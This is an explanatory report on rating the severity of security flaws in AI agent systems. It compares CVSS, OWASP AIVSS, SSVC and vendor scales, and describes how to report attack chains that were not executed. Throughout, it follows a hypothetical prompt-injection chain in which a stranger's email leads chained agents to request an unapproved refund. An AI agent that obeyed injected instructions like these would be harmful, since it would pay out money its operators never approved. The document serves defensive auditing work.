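OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology includes the likelihood and business loss that a CVSS base score leaves out. A scorer rates eight factors for likelihood from 0 to 9. Four concern the attackers, such as their motive and how many people could attempt the attack. The other four concern the flaw, such as how easy it is to discover and whether anyone would notice an attack. The scorer then rates the impact in the same way, either technical (such as lost or corrupted data) or business (such as financial damage or harm to reputation). An average below 3 is low, from 3 to below 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high. A grid combines the two levels:

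| | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High impact** | Medium | High | Critical |
| **Medium impact** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Low impact** | Note | Low | Medium |

Suppose the refund desk's likelihood factors average 6.5 because anyone can send an email and the reward is cash. If the shop would lose only a few refunds before noticing, the business impact might average 2, making the rating Medium. If a thief could repeat the trick hundreds of times, the impact might rise to 4 and the rating to High, but the CVSS score would be 8.6 in both cases.

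*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) applies both CVSS and the OWASP Risk Rating to threats collected in a review of 198 references on attacks and defences. It also describes different uses of language models, including chatbots and agents, and the design choices that affect which threats are relevant to a system, such as where prompts come from and which resources the model can reach. The paper's severity levels apply to general kinds of threat, so they can help an auditor decide what to test first, but they can't replace a score for a particular flaw. For example, the severity of prompt injection at the refund desk depends on what the payments agent can do.

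The OWASP method accounts for the shop's circumstances but requires more guesses. An auditor can often determine whether a flaw is reachable over a network, but has little evidence about how motivated an unknown thief would be.

### Do people agree on scores?

Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 people in the winter of 2020–21. Each participant scored four of eight weaknesses with CVSS version 3.1. The researchers focused on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope, which experts had described as difficult.

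For each of the five flaws the researchers used to study Scope, about 60 per cent of participants chose Unchanged and 40 per cent chose Changed. One participant compared people's answers to coin tosses. For Attack Vector, about 60 per cent chose Local and 40 per cent chose Network when scoring an Adobe Acrobat flaw exploited through a hostile PDF. For User Interaction, 58 per cent chose Required when scoring stored cross-site scripting. Auditors face the same three questions when they score emails to agents, so they will probably disagree in similar ways.

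Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the weaknesses, and 68 per cent changed the severity band of at least one. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30 per cent of participants had never read them. One participant chose Physical for Attack Vector just to lower the score to a level that seemed right.

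The researchers chose these metrics and most of the weaknesses because they expected disagreement, so the results probably overstate how often scorers disagree on an ordinary flaw. The participants also worked from short descriptions, whereas an auditor knows the system well. Even so, the study is a good reason to have two people score each finding separately and then discuss any metrics they scored differently.

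Many organisations, including software vendors, can assign CVE identifiers to flaws and publish scores for them. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared these scores with the NVD's. In their main analysis of 43,997 flaws published up to January 2025, the scores differed for 26,931, or 61 per cent. When vendors disagreed with the NVD, their scores tended to be higher, by about 1.2 points after allowing for other factors.

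Disagreement seems to have fallen since then. Before 2025, 48 per cent of these organisations typically gave scores that differed from the NVD's on at least one metric. Between February 2025 and March 2026, only 16 per cent did. However, this comparison counts a flaw as agreed if the NVD gave no score of its own. The NVD had a large backlog during this period, so some of the apparent improvement may be due to it scoring fewer flaws.

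Zhang and colleagues also asked the NVD, six of the scoring organisations and seven other experts why scores differ. Human error was one reason, but often both scores were reasonable. A vendor may know things about its product that the NVD doesn't, or one supplier may turn on a protection that another leaves off. When a flaw had several attack paths, one organisation scored the path with the worst impact, while others combined features of different paths. The refund desk has three paths to a payment, so its auditor should say which one the score describes.

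Carrying out an attack doesn't always determine its CVSS score. Two analysts built a working attack on runC, software that isolates programs from the rest of a computer. They rated Privileges Required as High because the attacker already needs administrator rights inside the isolated area. The NVD and two major Linux suppliers had chosen None, and a third supplier had chosen Low.

### Scoring by language models

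An auditor might ask a language model to score a finding. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) tested eight models on 240 reports from Huntr, a platform that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI software. The software's owners and the researchers who reported the flaws had already agreed on a vector for each one. With the best prompt, the models chose the right severity band for 49.58 per cent of reports. Always answering "Medium" would have been right for 39.17 per cent. Further training on similar reports raised one small model to 56.25 per cent, but Feng, Li and Zhang chose its settings using the same 240 reports, so this figure is probably too high.

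The models usually erred upwards. Every combination of model and prompt overestimated at least 45 per cent of the reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 Low flaws. Feng and colleagues examined four reports closely and identified three mistakes:

- The models treated harm that a report said "could" follow as if it had happened.
- They treated severe damage as evidence that Scope had changed.
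- When information was missing, they assumed the worst.

All three could inflate the refund desk's score. For example, a model might read that the intake agent follows strangers' instructions and add a data leak that no probe has shown.

Most of the models tested are now old, but the researchers also tried Claude Opus 5.5 on four reports, and its arithmetic was correct every time. For a report that a user could change an account's email address without a password, however, the model scored the flaw 6.1 on the assumption that an attacker could then take over the account. The score fell to 4.2 when the researchers rewrote the report to separate what the tester had observed from what the reporter claimed. The published scores for this flaw were 8.1 from Huntr and 3.5 from the NVD, so the correct score isn't clear.

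An auditor could separate the refund desk's finding in the same way. The auditor would write that a stranger's text may lead the payments agent to request an unapproved refund, and that the stub recorded a request for $40, but would list repeated $500 refunds only as a possible consequence.

Models do better on the short descriptions in public databases. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, tested several general-purpose models on more than 31,000 CVE entries. GPT-5 was the most precise, and Feng and colleagues put its average accuracy at about 79 per cent per metric. At that accuracy, only about 15 per cent of vectors would be completely correct if errors on the eight metrics were independent.

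Smaller models may also fail at the arithmetic. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), a model without special training wrote a score that matched its own vector in only 3.4 per cent of cases. Ordinary software can calculate the score from the vector instead, which makes the two consistent but not necessarily correct. The model's written scores were wrong by 1.58 points on average, while scores calculated from its vectors were wrong by 2.08, so a person still has to check each metric.

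### Criticism of the formula

Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University criticised CVSS in *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018). They argued, as Wunder and colleagues summarise it, that companies often use the base score as a measure of risk, and that the formula has no empirical or theoretical justification. For example, the refund desk's calculation replaces Low and High, which are only ranks, with 0.22 and 0.56, as if a High impact were about two and a half times as bad as a Low one. It then multiplies, adds and rounds the results. In 2021 the same researchers added that CVSS takes too little account of context and of danger to human life, for example from a flaw in a medical device.

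Version 4.0 addresses some of these criticisms. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* states more clearly that the base score doesn't measure risk, and new labels show which optional metrics a score includes, such as CVSS-B for a score that uses only the base metrics. Scorers can now record harm to people. The table based on expert comparisons replaces the unexplained weights, though those comparisons are opinions rather than measurements of the harm that flaws have caused.

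FIRST has also tried to reduce disagreement by clarifying its guidance. Zhang and colleagues report that, after version 4.0 came out, its CVSS group held several meetings about User Interaction and revised the guide. The group is now expanding its FAQ to explain why scores differ.

The scores are ranks in both versions. A flaw that scores 8 isn't twice as bad as one that scores 4, and two findings of 4 don't add up to one of 8. So the shop shouldn't average the scores in its audit report to judge whether the refund desk has become safer since the last audit.

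## Do AI agents need a severity scale of their own?

If the auditor treats the refund desk's agents and the payment service as one system, the flaw has a CVSS 4.0 base score of 8.7. The score would be the same if the agents shared no memory and took no orders from each other, as long as a stranger could still trigger a payment. OWASP argues that features like shared memory make a flaw more dangerous, and its draft scale for AI agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), adds to the CVSS score to account for them.

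Version 0.8 of the OWASP AIVSS scoring system came out on March 19, 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). It was still the current version in July.

### The argument for a new scale

In the version 0.8 document, OWASP describes an agent's abilities as a "force multiplier" for ordinary flaws. An agent can combine several weaknesses on its own to reach a goal. It uses tools to turn language into actions, so a flaw in one system can do harm in another. Its behaviour also varies from run to run.

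OWASP gives the example of an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool. OWASP considers the same flaw catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor without anyone's approval, and would raise its severity from High to Critical.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets AI shopping agents pay on a user's behalf with signed authorisations. One threat is the reuse of a valid authorisation. A single agent can reuse it for one payment after another, but a group of agents can use it for many payments at once and so spend the money much faster. The paper gives both designs the same CVSS score of 8.9.

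### How AIVSS works

The assessor starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score. OWASP rules out version 3.1 scores because the two versions have different metrics. The assessor then rates ten features of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1:

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical work | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
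| Tools | None, or read-only | Can make changes within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Ordinary language for finding and answering things | Ordinary language drives plans and tool use |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Some variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails |
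| Opacity | Full record of each decision | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within one session | Long-term memory |
| Identity | One fixed account | A few limited switches | Takes on other roles as it runs |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex orchestration |
| Self-modification | Fixed set-up | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools, or write and run code |

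The sum of the ten ratings determines how much to add to the CVSS score:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if no exploit is known. The default is 0.97. OWASP sets that value close to 1 because many attacks on agents are plain text that anyone can copy.

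The mitigation factor is 1.0 for weak or missing defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The default is 1.0. A defence counts as strong only if it works reliably under real conditions and someone has validated it. The final score uses the same severity bands as CVSS.

One of OWASP's ten worked examples, on cascading failures, resembles the refund desk. An attacker sends a hostile message to a customer-facing agent, which passes it on, and the agents behind it fail or corrupt data. The CVSS score is 7.1. Autonomy, language, context, non-determinism, opacity and multi-agent work each get 1, and the other four factors each get 0.5, for a total of 8.

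1. Gap to the maximum = 10 − 7.1 = 2.9
2. Uplift = 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 2.25
3. Score = (7.1 + 2.25) × 1.0 = 9.35, which OWASP rounds from 9.3504 to **9.4**

The finding moves from High to Critical, but its initial rating is open to question. OWASP says the first agent only passes the message on, yet the CVSS vector rates that agent's loss of availability as High. Without this loss, the base score would be lower.

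For the refund desk, an auditor might score autonomy, language, non-determinism, persistence and multi-agent work at 1 each. Tools would get 0.5 because of the $500 limit, context 0.5 because the agents use only emails and orders, and opacity 0.5 because the shop keeps partial logs. Identity and self-modification would get 0. The sum is 6.5. With the default threat multiplier, the uplift is 0.82 and the AIVSS score is 9.5.

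### Most findings end up near the top

At a factor sum of 8, with the default multipliers, the formula simplifies to 7.76 + 0.224 × CVSS. Even a trivial flaw scores at least 7.8, which is High, and any flaw with a CVSS score above about 5.3 becomes Critical. The next table gives the thresholds for other factor sums.

| Factor sum | Lowest CVSS score that becomes at least High | Lowest CVSS score that becomes Critical |
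|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 8.0 |
| 6.5 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 8 | Any | 5.4 |
| 9.5 | Any | Any |

High factor sums are normal in OWASP's examples, where the lowest is 6.5:

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
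| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

These ten examples cover all four CVSS bands from Low to Critical, but on AIVSS seven are Critical and three are High. OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so a 9.7 is no more urgent than a 9.4. A company that followed this advice would have little basis for deciding which of the seven Critical findings to fix first.

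AIVSS can rank findings from different systems in a different order than CVSS does, which OWASP presents as its purpose. Within one system, the order may stay the same. If every flaw on the refund desk had the same factor sum and multipliers, the AIVSS order would match the CVSS order, apart from some new ties.

The uplift also shrinks as the flaw gets worse, because it is a share of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. This fits poorly with the idea of a force multiplier. In the reused-authorisation example, moving from one agent to several raised the factor sum from 4 to 5. For those figures, the version 0.8 formula gives 9.3 for one agent and 9.4 for several, so the difference that justified a new scale barely changes the score.

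### Mitigation can outweigh everything else

Strong mitigation can bring OWASP's final score below the CVSS score, even though OWASP calls the CVSS score a "risk floor" to which agentic risk is added. This happens because the mitigation factor multiplies the whole score, including the CVSS part. The cascading-failure example has a CVSS score of 7.1, but its final score with strong mitigation is 6.3. With the same factor sum, any strongly mitigated flaw with a CVSS score above about 6.1 would also score lower than its CVSS score.

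The mitigation factor also caps the score. A finding with strong mitigation can score at most 6.7 (10 × 0.67), so it can never be rated above Medium. With partial mitigation the maximum is 8.3, so a finding can never be Critical. OWASP could keep the floor by applying the mitigation factor only to the uplift, in which case strong mitigation would lower the cascading-failure score to 8.6.

How much a defence lowers the score can depend on which field the auditor records it in. Suppose the shop decides that a clerk must approve every refund. The auditor could record this in CVSS's User Interaction metric, in the autonomy factor or in the mitigation factor. An auditor who changed all three would count the same approval step three times. Changing only the autonomy factor, from 1 to 0, lowers the refund desk's score from 9.5 to 9.4. Changing only the mitigation factor, to 0.67, lowers it to 6.4.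 Two auditors could therefore report the same desk as Critical and Medium.

### Factors that overlap

All ten factors count equally, so long-term memory adds as much to the score as broad control over a company's cloud systems. Several factors are also related. An agent that plans in ordinary language will usually behave less predictably and make decisions that are harder to trace, so this one design choice can raise the language, non-determinism and opacity ratings together.

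The non-determinism factor can even lower the score when an attack becomes more reliable. The refund desk's orchestrator acted on the false note in 8 of 20 runs. If it had acted on the note every time, the auditor could reasonably lower non-determinism from 1 to 0, and the AIVSS score would fall from 9.5 to 9.4. OWASP says that varying behaviour calls for thinking in probabilities, but the formula doesn't include an attack success rate.

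It is also unclear what the factors describe. The table of ratings covers an agent's general abilities, but OWASP's examples often rate only the abilities that matter to one attack. In the impersonation example, where a criminal uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive, the ratings apply to the criminal's own software, not to any agent the victim runs.

Other examples depart from the written ratings. In the memory example, an agent gets 1 for self-modification because it retrieves text from a poisoned database, but the table requires an agent to change its tools or run code for that rating. With 0 for self-modification, the score would be 8.4 instead of 8.9. If the scale's own examples apply its definitions loosely, auditors probably will too.

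Aviv and colleagues added rules to prevent this when they used the earlier version, 0.5. They counted non-determinism only if a language model's decision helped the attack succeed, and self-modification only if the agent could change its own code, prompt, settings or policy while running. An auditor using version 0.8 could adopt the same rules.

### OWASP's caveats and the evidence so far

OWASP acknowledges some of these limits. It says AIVSS scores are ranks and should not be averaged, which is also true of CVSS scores. It describes 0.67 as a provisional value that its contributors agreed on, and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their defences work.

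It also sensibly recommends limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before spending much effort on the technical flaw when a finding has a low CVSS score and a large uplift. This advice depends on the individual factor ratings, so they are often more useful to the owner than the total.

The formula has changed more than the constants. Version 0.5 averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum, then multiplied the result by the threat and mitigation values. Aviv and colleagues used that version to score the threat of hostile text influencing a payment before the user signs it. The threat had a CVSS score of 8.3 and a factor sum of 6.5, and its final score was 7.2. With the same numbers, version 0.8 gives 9.4. The comparison is approximate because one of the ten factors also changed between versions.

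Aviv and colleagues also tested whether people agree on the scores. Eight raters from universities and industry filled in the CVSS metrics and the ten factors for a selection of 25 threats, and the researchers calculated the severity bands. The bands matched the original assessment in 111 of 120 ratings. This is encouraging, but people will often agree by chance when most findings share a band. Averaging pulls scores towards the middle, and only 8 of the 48 threats in the full list reached High in any design. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.52 to 0.98.

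These results do not test version 0.8. Raters might agree on its bands just as often, because the formula rates so many findings Critical, but their agreement would not show that the band was right.

OWASP cites a December 2025 survey of its contributors as support for version 0.8. They ranked access control violations as the most severe risk, followed by unsafe interaction with critical systems and goal manipulation, and put cascading failures near the bottom. The scores in the worked examples don't match this ranking, since goal manipulation has the lowest score of the ten and cascading failures are rated Critical. Each example covers only one scenario, so the mismatch doesn't prove the formula wrong, but the survey gives it little support.

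The average ratings in the survey differed by at most 31 per cent of the full range. OWASP takes this as a reason for a "weighted" scoring method, although version 0.8 gives every factor the same weight. Showing whether findings with higher scores cause larger losses would require data on real incidents, which a survey of opinions doesn't provide.

### Can a company keep the scores up to date?

Westcott (2026), in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, doubts that most organisations can use AIVSS. He is head of threat research at Spektion, which sells software that monitors how programs behave, so he has a commercial interest in a different approach. He points out that an assessor needs detailed knowledge of the system and expertise in both AI and security. An agent's developers may have these, but several AIVSS factors depend on how a customer sets the agent up.

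OWASP also wants a new assessment whenever a change might alter the system's risk. Westcott counted 555 stable releases of OpenAI's Codex between January 1 and mid-July 2026, or nearly three a day. If 3 per cent of them required a new assessment, an organisation would have to rescore each flaw at least 15 times in about six months.

This is a fair objection to keeping hundreds of scores current, but it matters less for one audit. Recalculating a score takes minutes, far less time than repeating the probes, which the shop has to do after a significant change whichever scale it uses.

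OWASP's AIVSS examples score invented scenarios that have no CVE, which contradicts Westcott's further claim that AIVSS needs a published CVE to start from.

### The case for staying with CVSS

CVSS 4.0 already covers some of the extra harm in its subsequent-system metrics. OWASP tells assessors to include in those metrics every system the agent can reach through its tools, delegated tasks and messages. AIVSS then adds points for tools and multi-agent work. In the orchestration example, the orchestrator's control over other agents raises both the CVSS impact and the multi-agent factor, so that control counts twice.

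An owner can also use the optional environmental metrics, for example to give integrity more weight if false payments would be especially damaging. CVSS 4.0 has supplemental labels, such as whether an attacker can automate the attack and how easily the system recovers. These labels do not change the score, but they are useful for assessing an agent that answers email all day.

Bug-bounty programmes have a practical reason to keep a scale that researchers and companies both know. Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* argues that CVSS is still the right tool for many AI security findings, but that the measure for AI safety problems, such as harmful or offensive answers, should depend on the customer. For example, a children's education company and a film studio may reasonably disagree about how serious a violent reply is.

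CVSS still has no base metric for delayed effects, such as a false note in the refund desk's memory that could affect other customers' requests weeks later. The score also doesn't reflect how hard it would be to find out which agent made the mistake. These gaps are good reasons to describe memory and delegation in a finding, but weaker reasons to convert them into a number, because the conversion uses constants that nobody has checked against actual harm.

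### Decision trees

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, uses a decision tree instead of a score. The assessor answers a few multiple-choice questions, and the tree maps the answers to an action. CISA uses a version with four outcomes, in increasing order of urgency: Track, Track*, Attend and Act.

One of the questions combines the flaw's effect on an organisation's work with its effect on the public. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), a comparison of four scoring systems, gives the combinations:

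| Role of the affected system | Minimal public harm | Material public harm | Irreversible public harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Low | Medium | High |
| Supports essential work | Medium | Medium | High |
| Essential | High | High | High |

The refund desk supports the shop's main business, and a false refund does little harm to the public, so the answer is Medium. The same chain of weaknesses in a hospital's medicine-ordering system could make the answer High.

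The shop could also write its own small decision tree. If anyone has exploited a flaw, the shop switches off the payments agent that day. If nobody has, but a stranger could get a refund without a person approving it, the shop fixes the flaw before the next release. Any other flaw goes into the normal repair schedule. The shop would have to fix the refund chain before the next release. Requiring a clerk's approval would move it to the normal schedule, and everyone could see why the decision changed.

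The drawback is that each organisation chooses its own questions and outcomes, so a supplier with a thousand customers cannot publish a single decision that suits them all, as it could a CVSS base score. People can also disagree about the answers, as they do with CVSS metrics.

OWASP wants to combine SSVC with AIVSS, and CERT/CC has drawn up a decision table for this purpose. The table includes an "Agentic Impact Level", which assessors can work out from several smaller tables. Another part of the table rates what a compromise would do to the organisation. Its top level covers threats to the organisation's survival, to public safety or to critical infrastructure. Repeated false refunds would better fit the description of moderate financial loss.

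An online tool, *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, uses the AIVSS factors but does not calculate an AIVSS score. It sorts findings first by whether the factors are present, uncertain or not yet evaluated, and then by CVSS band. This is simpler than the formula, but it would put a Medium flaw with a confirmed factor ahead of a Critical flaw whose factors are uncertain, so an owner should check the order before following it.

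### Vendors' severity classes

A software company can instead decide in advance how serious each kind of flaw is. Microsoft does this in its *Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, a table of common types of AI flaw with a severity class for each. The company's Security Response Center uses the table to sort incoming reports and also considers how easy each flaw is to exploit. Outside researchers can read the table before they submit a report, which should reduce arguments about the result.

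The security company NetSPI based a testing framework on Microsoft's categories, and the two companies have applied it to more than 70 Microsoft products. NetSPI says such tests previously had no established standard, which made it hard to set their scope or judge severity consistently.

Classes work best when a company sees many similar flaws in its own products. They are less suited to a single system such as the refund desk. A single class for all prompt injection might be too high for a chatbot that only answers questions and too low for an agent that pays people.

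Microsoft's separate *Vulnerability Severity Classification for Windows* has a rule that helps with this problem. If an attacker can combine a flaw with a feature that works as designed and achieve something worse, Microsoft rates the flaw at the higher class. An auditor applying this rule to the refund desk would rate the email injection as an unauthorised payment, because the agents are supposed to write notes and issue refunds. The rule suits agents well because so many of their failures involve features that work as intended.

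Some vendors have also built numerical scales. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Severity Index (AISSI)* combines five ratings, each from 0 to 10. The importance of the affected systems and data carries 25 per cent of the weight, and how easily the problem spreads between agents and other components carries 20 per cent. The index gives more weight to observed evidence than to hypothetical worst cases, which would suit a cautious audit, but its scores are hard to compare with those from other scales.

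The methods have different users:

| Method | Result | Examples of users |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Score from 0 to 10 | Most auditors and the public vulnerability databases |
| AIVSS | Score from 0 to 10 | Aviv and colleagues, who used version 0.5 for research |
| SSVC | An action | CISA |
| Microsoft's AI classes | A severity class | Microsoft, and NetSPI when testing Microsoft's products |
| AISSI | Weighted score | PointGuard AI |
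| OWASP's top 10 lists and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | A category, without a severity | Spektion |

For the refund desk, the auditor should report the CVSS 4.0 score with its vector, then explain in a sentence or two that the false note persists and that one agent acts on what another tells it. If the shop also asks for an AIVSS score, the auditor should give the version, all ten factor ratings and both multipliers, because "9.5" alone doesn't show the choices that matter most.

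## How should a chain that was not executed be reported and scored?

The refund desk's scores are all based on the assumption that a stranger can get a refund, but the auditor never let a payment go through. Reporting that strangers can steal refunds by email would therefore overstate the finding. The shop might then shut down the desk or warn its insurer about a theft that may be impossible. If the payment company turned out to reject such requests, the shop's engineers would have good reason to doubt the rest of the report.

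The opposite error is to leave the chain out because the auditor can't prove the last step. The rules of engagement forbade that step, so the lack of proof isn't evidence that it would fail. Without the chain, the shop would receive separate, modest findings about an intake agent that follows instructions it should ignore, a false note, and an orchestrator that accepts input without checking it. The shop might reasonably put off fixing them all until next year.

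### A status for each link

The auditor can avoid both errors by giving every link a status that shows what kind of evidence supports it:

| Status | What the auditor has | Example from the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | An observed effect on the live system | None so far |
| Demonstrated on a copy or stub | An observed effect on a copy, or a request that a stub recorded | The orchestrator asks for an unapproved refund |
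| Inferred from code or permissions | Code or settings that allow the step, which nobody has tried | The payment company pays the refund |
| Assumed | No direct evidence, though the chain needs the step to work | The orchestrator obeys a hostile delivery note from the checkout page |

A chain is only as well evidenced as the step with the weakest evidence. The auditor saw the refund chain work on the copy up to the point where the payments agent called the stub, but inferred the payment itself from the agent's permissions. The payment company could refuse the payment, which would leave the thief with nothing, so the status of the whole chain is "inferred".

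This rule sets an upper limit on the strength of the evidence for a chain. Links that work separately may not work together, for example if the auditor tested the orchestrator with a carefully written note that the intake agent would never produce. The refund desk's auditor reduced this risk by using a note the intake agent had written and a message the orchestrator had sent. The evidence is also weaker for a chain with five inferred links than for a chain with one, but both get the same overall status, so the report should list every link. In the AgentLens study of coding agents, only about 63 per cent of suspected paths led to a confirmed vulnerability.

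Researchers who collect attack chains have to make similar distinctions. In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a program that checks agents' tool calls before they run. They assembled 153 records of attack chains. To count as verified, a record had to include an observed execution or refusal, so a verified record may describe an attack that was refused. Of the 77 chains they added later, 17 succeeded on both of the agent programs they used.

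Zhang and colleagues also separate four outcomes: the agent called a tool, the call matched the expected tool and recipient, the attack met its stated criterion, and the outside effect happened. In one messaging test, the agent called the expected tool with the expected recipient, but it was only doing the legitimate task, so counting that call as a successful attack would have been wrong.

One of their cases closely resembles the refund desk. An agent merged old session records, including a forged approval, into its history. The researchers observed the agent's request to write the forgery into the history, but they never observed a later payment based on it, so they call that payment a "modeled" consequence. By the same standard, the refund desk's auditor observed a request for $40 and modeled the payment.

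An auditor should also report failed attempts, including chains that agents refused, since a reader who saw only the successes would think the system weaker than it is. For example, Zhang and colleagues tried 20 candidate chains in three later batches. They added the 14 that worked on at least one agent program to their collection and also reported the six that failed.

### Severity and confidence in separate fields

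Combining severity with confidence in one number hides what the owner should do next. Suppose an auditor halves the refund desk's 8.6 because the evidence is incomplete. The resulting 4.3 looks the same as the score of a fully confirmed minor flaw. The minor flaw needs a routine repair, while the refund chain needs another test or an urgent precaution.

Some scales do combine them. Code4rena's *Severity categorization* sets the rules for contests in which people look for flaws in blockchain programs. It allows a Medium rating for a loss that depends on "a hypothetical attack path with stated assumptions". An indirect loss is High only if the path is valid and free of "hand-wavy hypotheticals". This sensibly discourages contestants from inflating weak ideas when their payment depends on the rating. In an audit, it could lower the ranking of a dangerous chain just because the auditor followed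 the audit's rules and stopped before executing it.

Trail of Bits rates each flaw for severity and difficulty. Its *Every part of the report does a job* defines severity as what could happen and difficulty as how hard the flaw is to reach, so an easy Medium flaw can matter more than a hard Critical one. Trail of Bits' *Obsidian Sync Security Assessment* (2025), an audit of a note-taking app's synchronisation service, also allows "Undetermined" for either rating when the auditors did not establish the extent of the risk or the difficulty of an attack during the engagement.

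Writing "undetermined" is more honest than guessing, but it doesn't express doubt about whether a flaw exists. The refund desk's auditor knows roughly how bad a false refund would be and how a thief would go about it, but not whether the last step works, so the finding still needs a confidence field.

Rating the difficulty of each weakness separately can also mislead when the weaknesses form a chain. Trail of Bits rates difficulty as High if an attacker must discover other weaknesses first. On its own, the orchestrator's trust in false notes would be rated High difficulty, because an attacker needs a way to plant one. The complete chain starts with an ordinary email, so its difficulty is probably Medium, the rating for an attack that requires someone to write an exploit or know the system well. The auditor should therefore rate the difficulty of the whole chain as well as that of each part.

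Every finding by Trail of Bits includes an exploit scenario, a short description of what an attacker would do. This is a good place for the unexecuted part of a chain, because readers can easily distinguish it from what the auditors found. For example, one finding in the Obsidian audit concerns passwords left in the company's source code. The evidence is the output of a scanning tool, which marked the passwords as verified. In the exploit scenario, someone called Alice gets into the code repository, finds the passwords and uses them to disrupt the company's operations.

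### Scoring the chain as a whole

CVSS scores individual vulnerabilities, but FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) also explains how to score chains. The analyst lists each vulnerability with its own score, then scores the combination separately, using the least restrictive exploitability values and the most serious impact values.

FIRST's example chains two security flaws. Flaw A gives complete control of a computer, but only to someone who already has an account on it. Flaw B lets a stranger run code on the computer over the internet if a user does something to help, but the effects are limited. A stranger can use B to get the local access that A requires. The chain therefore has B's ease of attack and A's impact, because a stranger on the internet can take complete control of the computer if a user helps.

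The same method works with the version 3.1 formula. In the table below, the later links require low privileges because an attacker must already influence another agent:

| What the auditor scores | Privileges | Integrity impact | Scope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email steers the intake agent | None | Low | Unchanged | 5.3 |
| The intake agent writes a false note | Low | Low | Unchanged | 4.3 |
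| The orchestrator accepts the note | Low | Low | Unchanged | 4.3 |
| The payments agent gets an unapproved refund | Low | High | Changed | 7.7 |
| The whole chain | None | High | Changed | 8.6 |

The chain scores higher than any of its links. If an auditor reported only the three links before the payment, the shop would see no score above 5.3.

An auditor who applies "least restrictive" mechanically can score a chain too high. In the refund chain, the email gives the attacker the influence that the later links require, so the auditor can drop those links' privilege requirement. If a clerk had to approve each refund, the email would not remove that obstacle, but choosing the easiest value for every metric would still set User Interaction to None. The auditor should keep any obstacle that the earlier links leave in place. Here, keeping the clerk's approval would lower the score from 8.6 to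 7.4.

Nagaraja and Bahsi, in their attack-defence trees, do the reverse and set the difficulty of the whole path by its hardest step. This would keep the low-privilege requirement and give the refund chain a score of 7.7. Their rule is safer when each step is a separate obstacle. FIRST's rule fits better here because the attacker has just obtained the required privileges, so counting them again would count the same difficulty twice.

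If only the individual scores are published, readers have to work out the severity of the chain themselves. In May 2026, four flaws in OpenClaw became public under the name "Claw Chain", each with its own score. Readers could tell from the name that the flaws work together, but they couldn't tell how serious the combination is from the four scores. Under FIRST's guidance, the published scores would also include one for the chain.

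FIRST tells analysts using CVSS to limit the impact they score to a final outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve. In its example, a web server reveals the administrator's password to a stranger. The analyst should score the leaked password but not a takeover of the server, unless they know the stranger has somewhere to log in.

The refund desk passes this test. The payments agent issues ordinary refunds every day with the same credential, and the auditor found no setting that would treat an unapproved refund differently. The hostile delivery note would not pass yet, because nobody knows whether the orchestrator would obey it. The auditor should describe that path but not score it as having the full impact of a payment.

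### Exploit maturity and report confidence

In version 3.1, optional metrics can lower a base score when the evidence is incomplete. Exploit Code Maturity describes how well developed the known attacks are. Its values include Unproven, for a theoretical attack or one with no available code, and Proof-of-Concept, for a demonstration that would not work on most systems without changes. Report Confidence describes how certain it is that the flaw exists and that the technical details are right. Its Reasonable value means that researchers can reproduce the flaw and verify at least one impact but haven't fully confirmed its cause or all the interactions involved.

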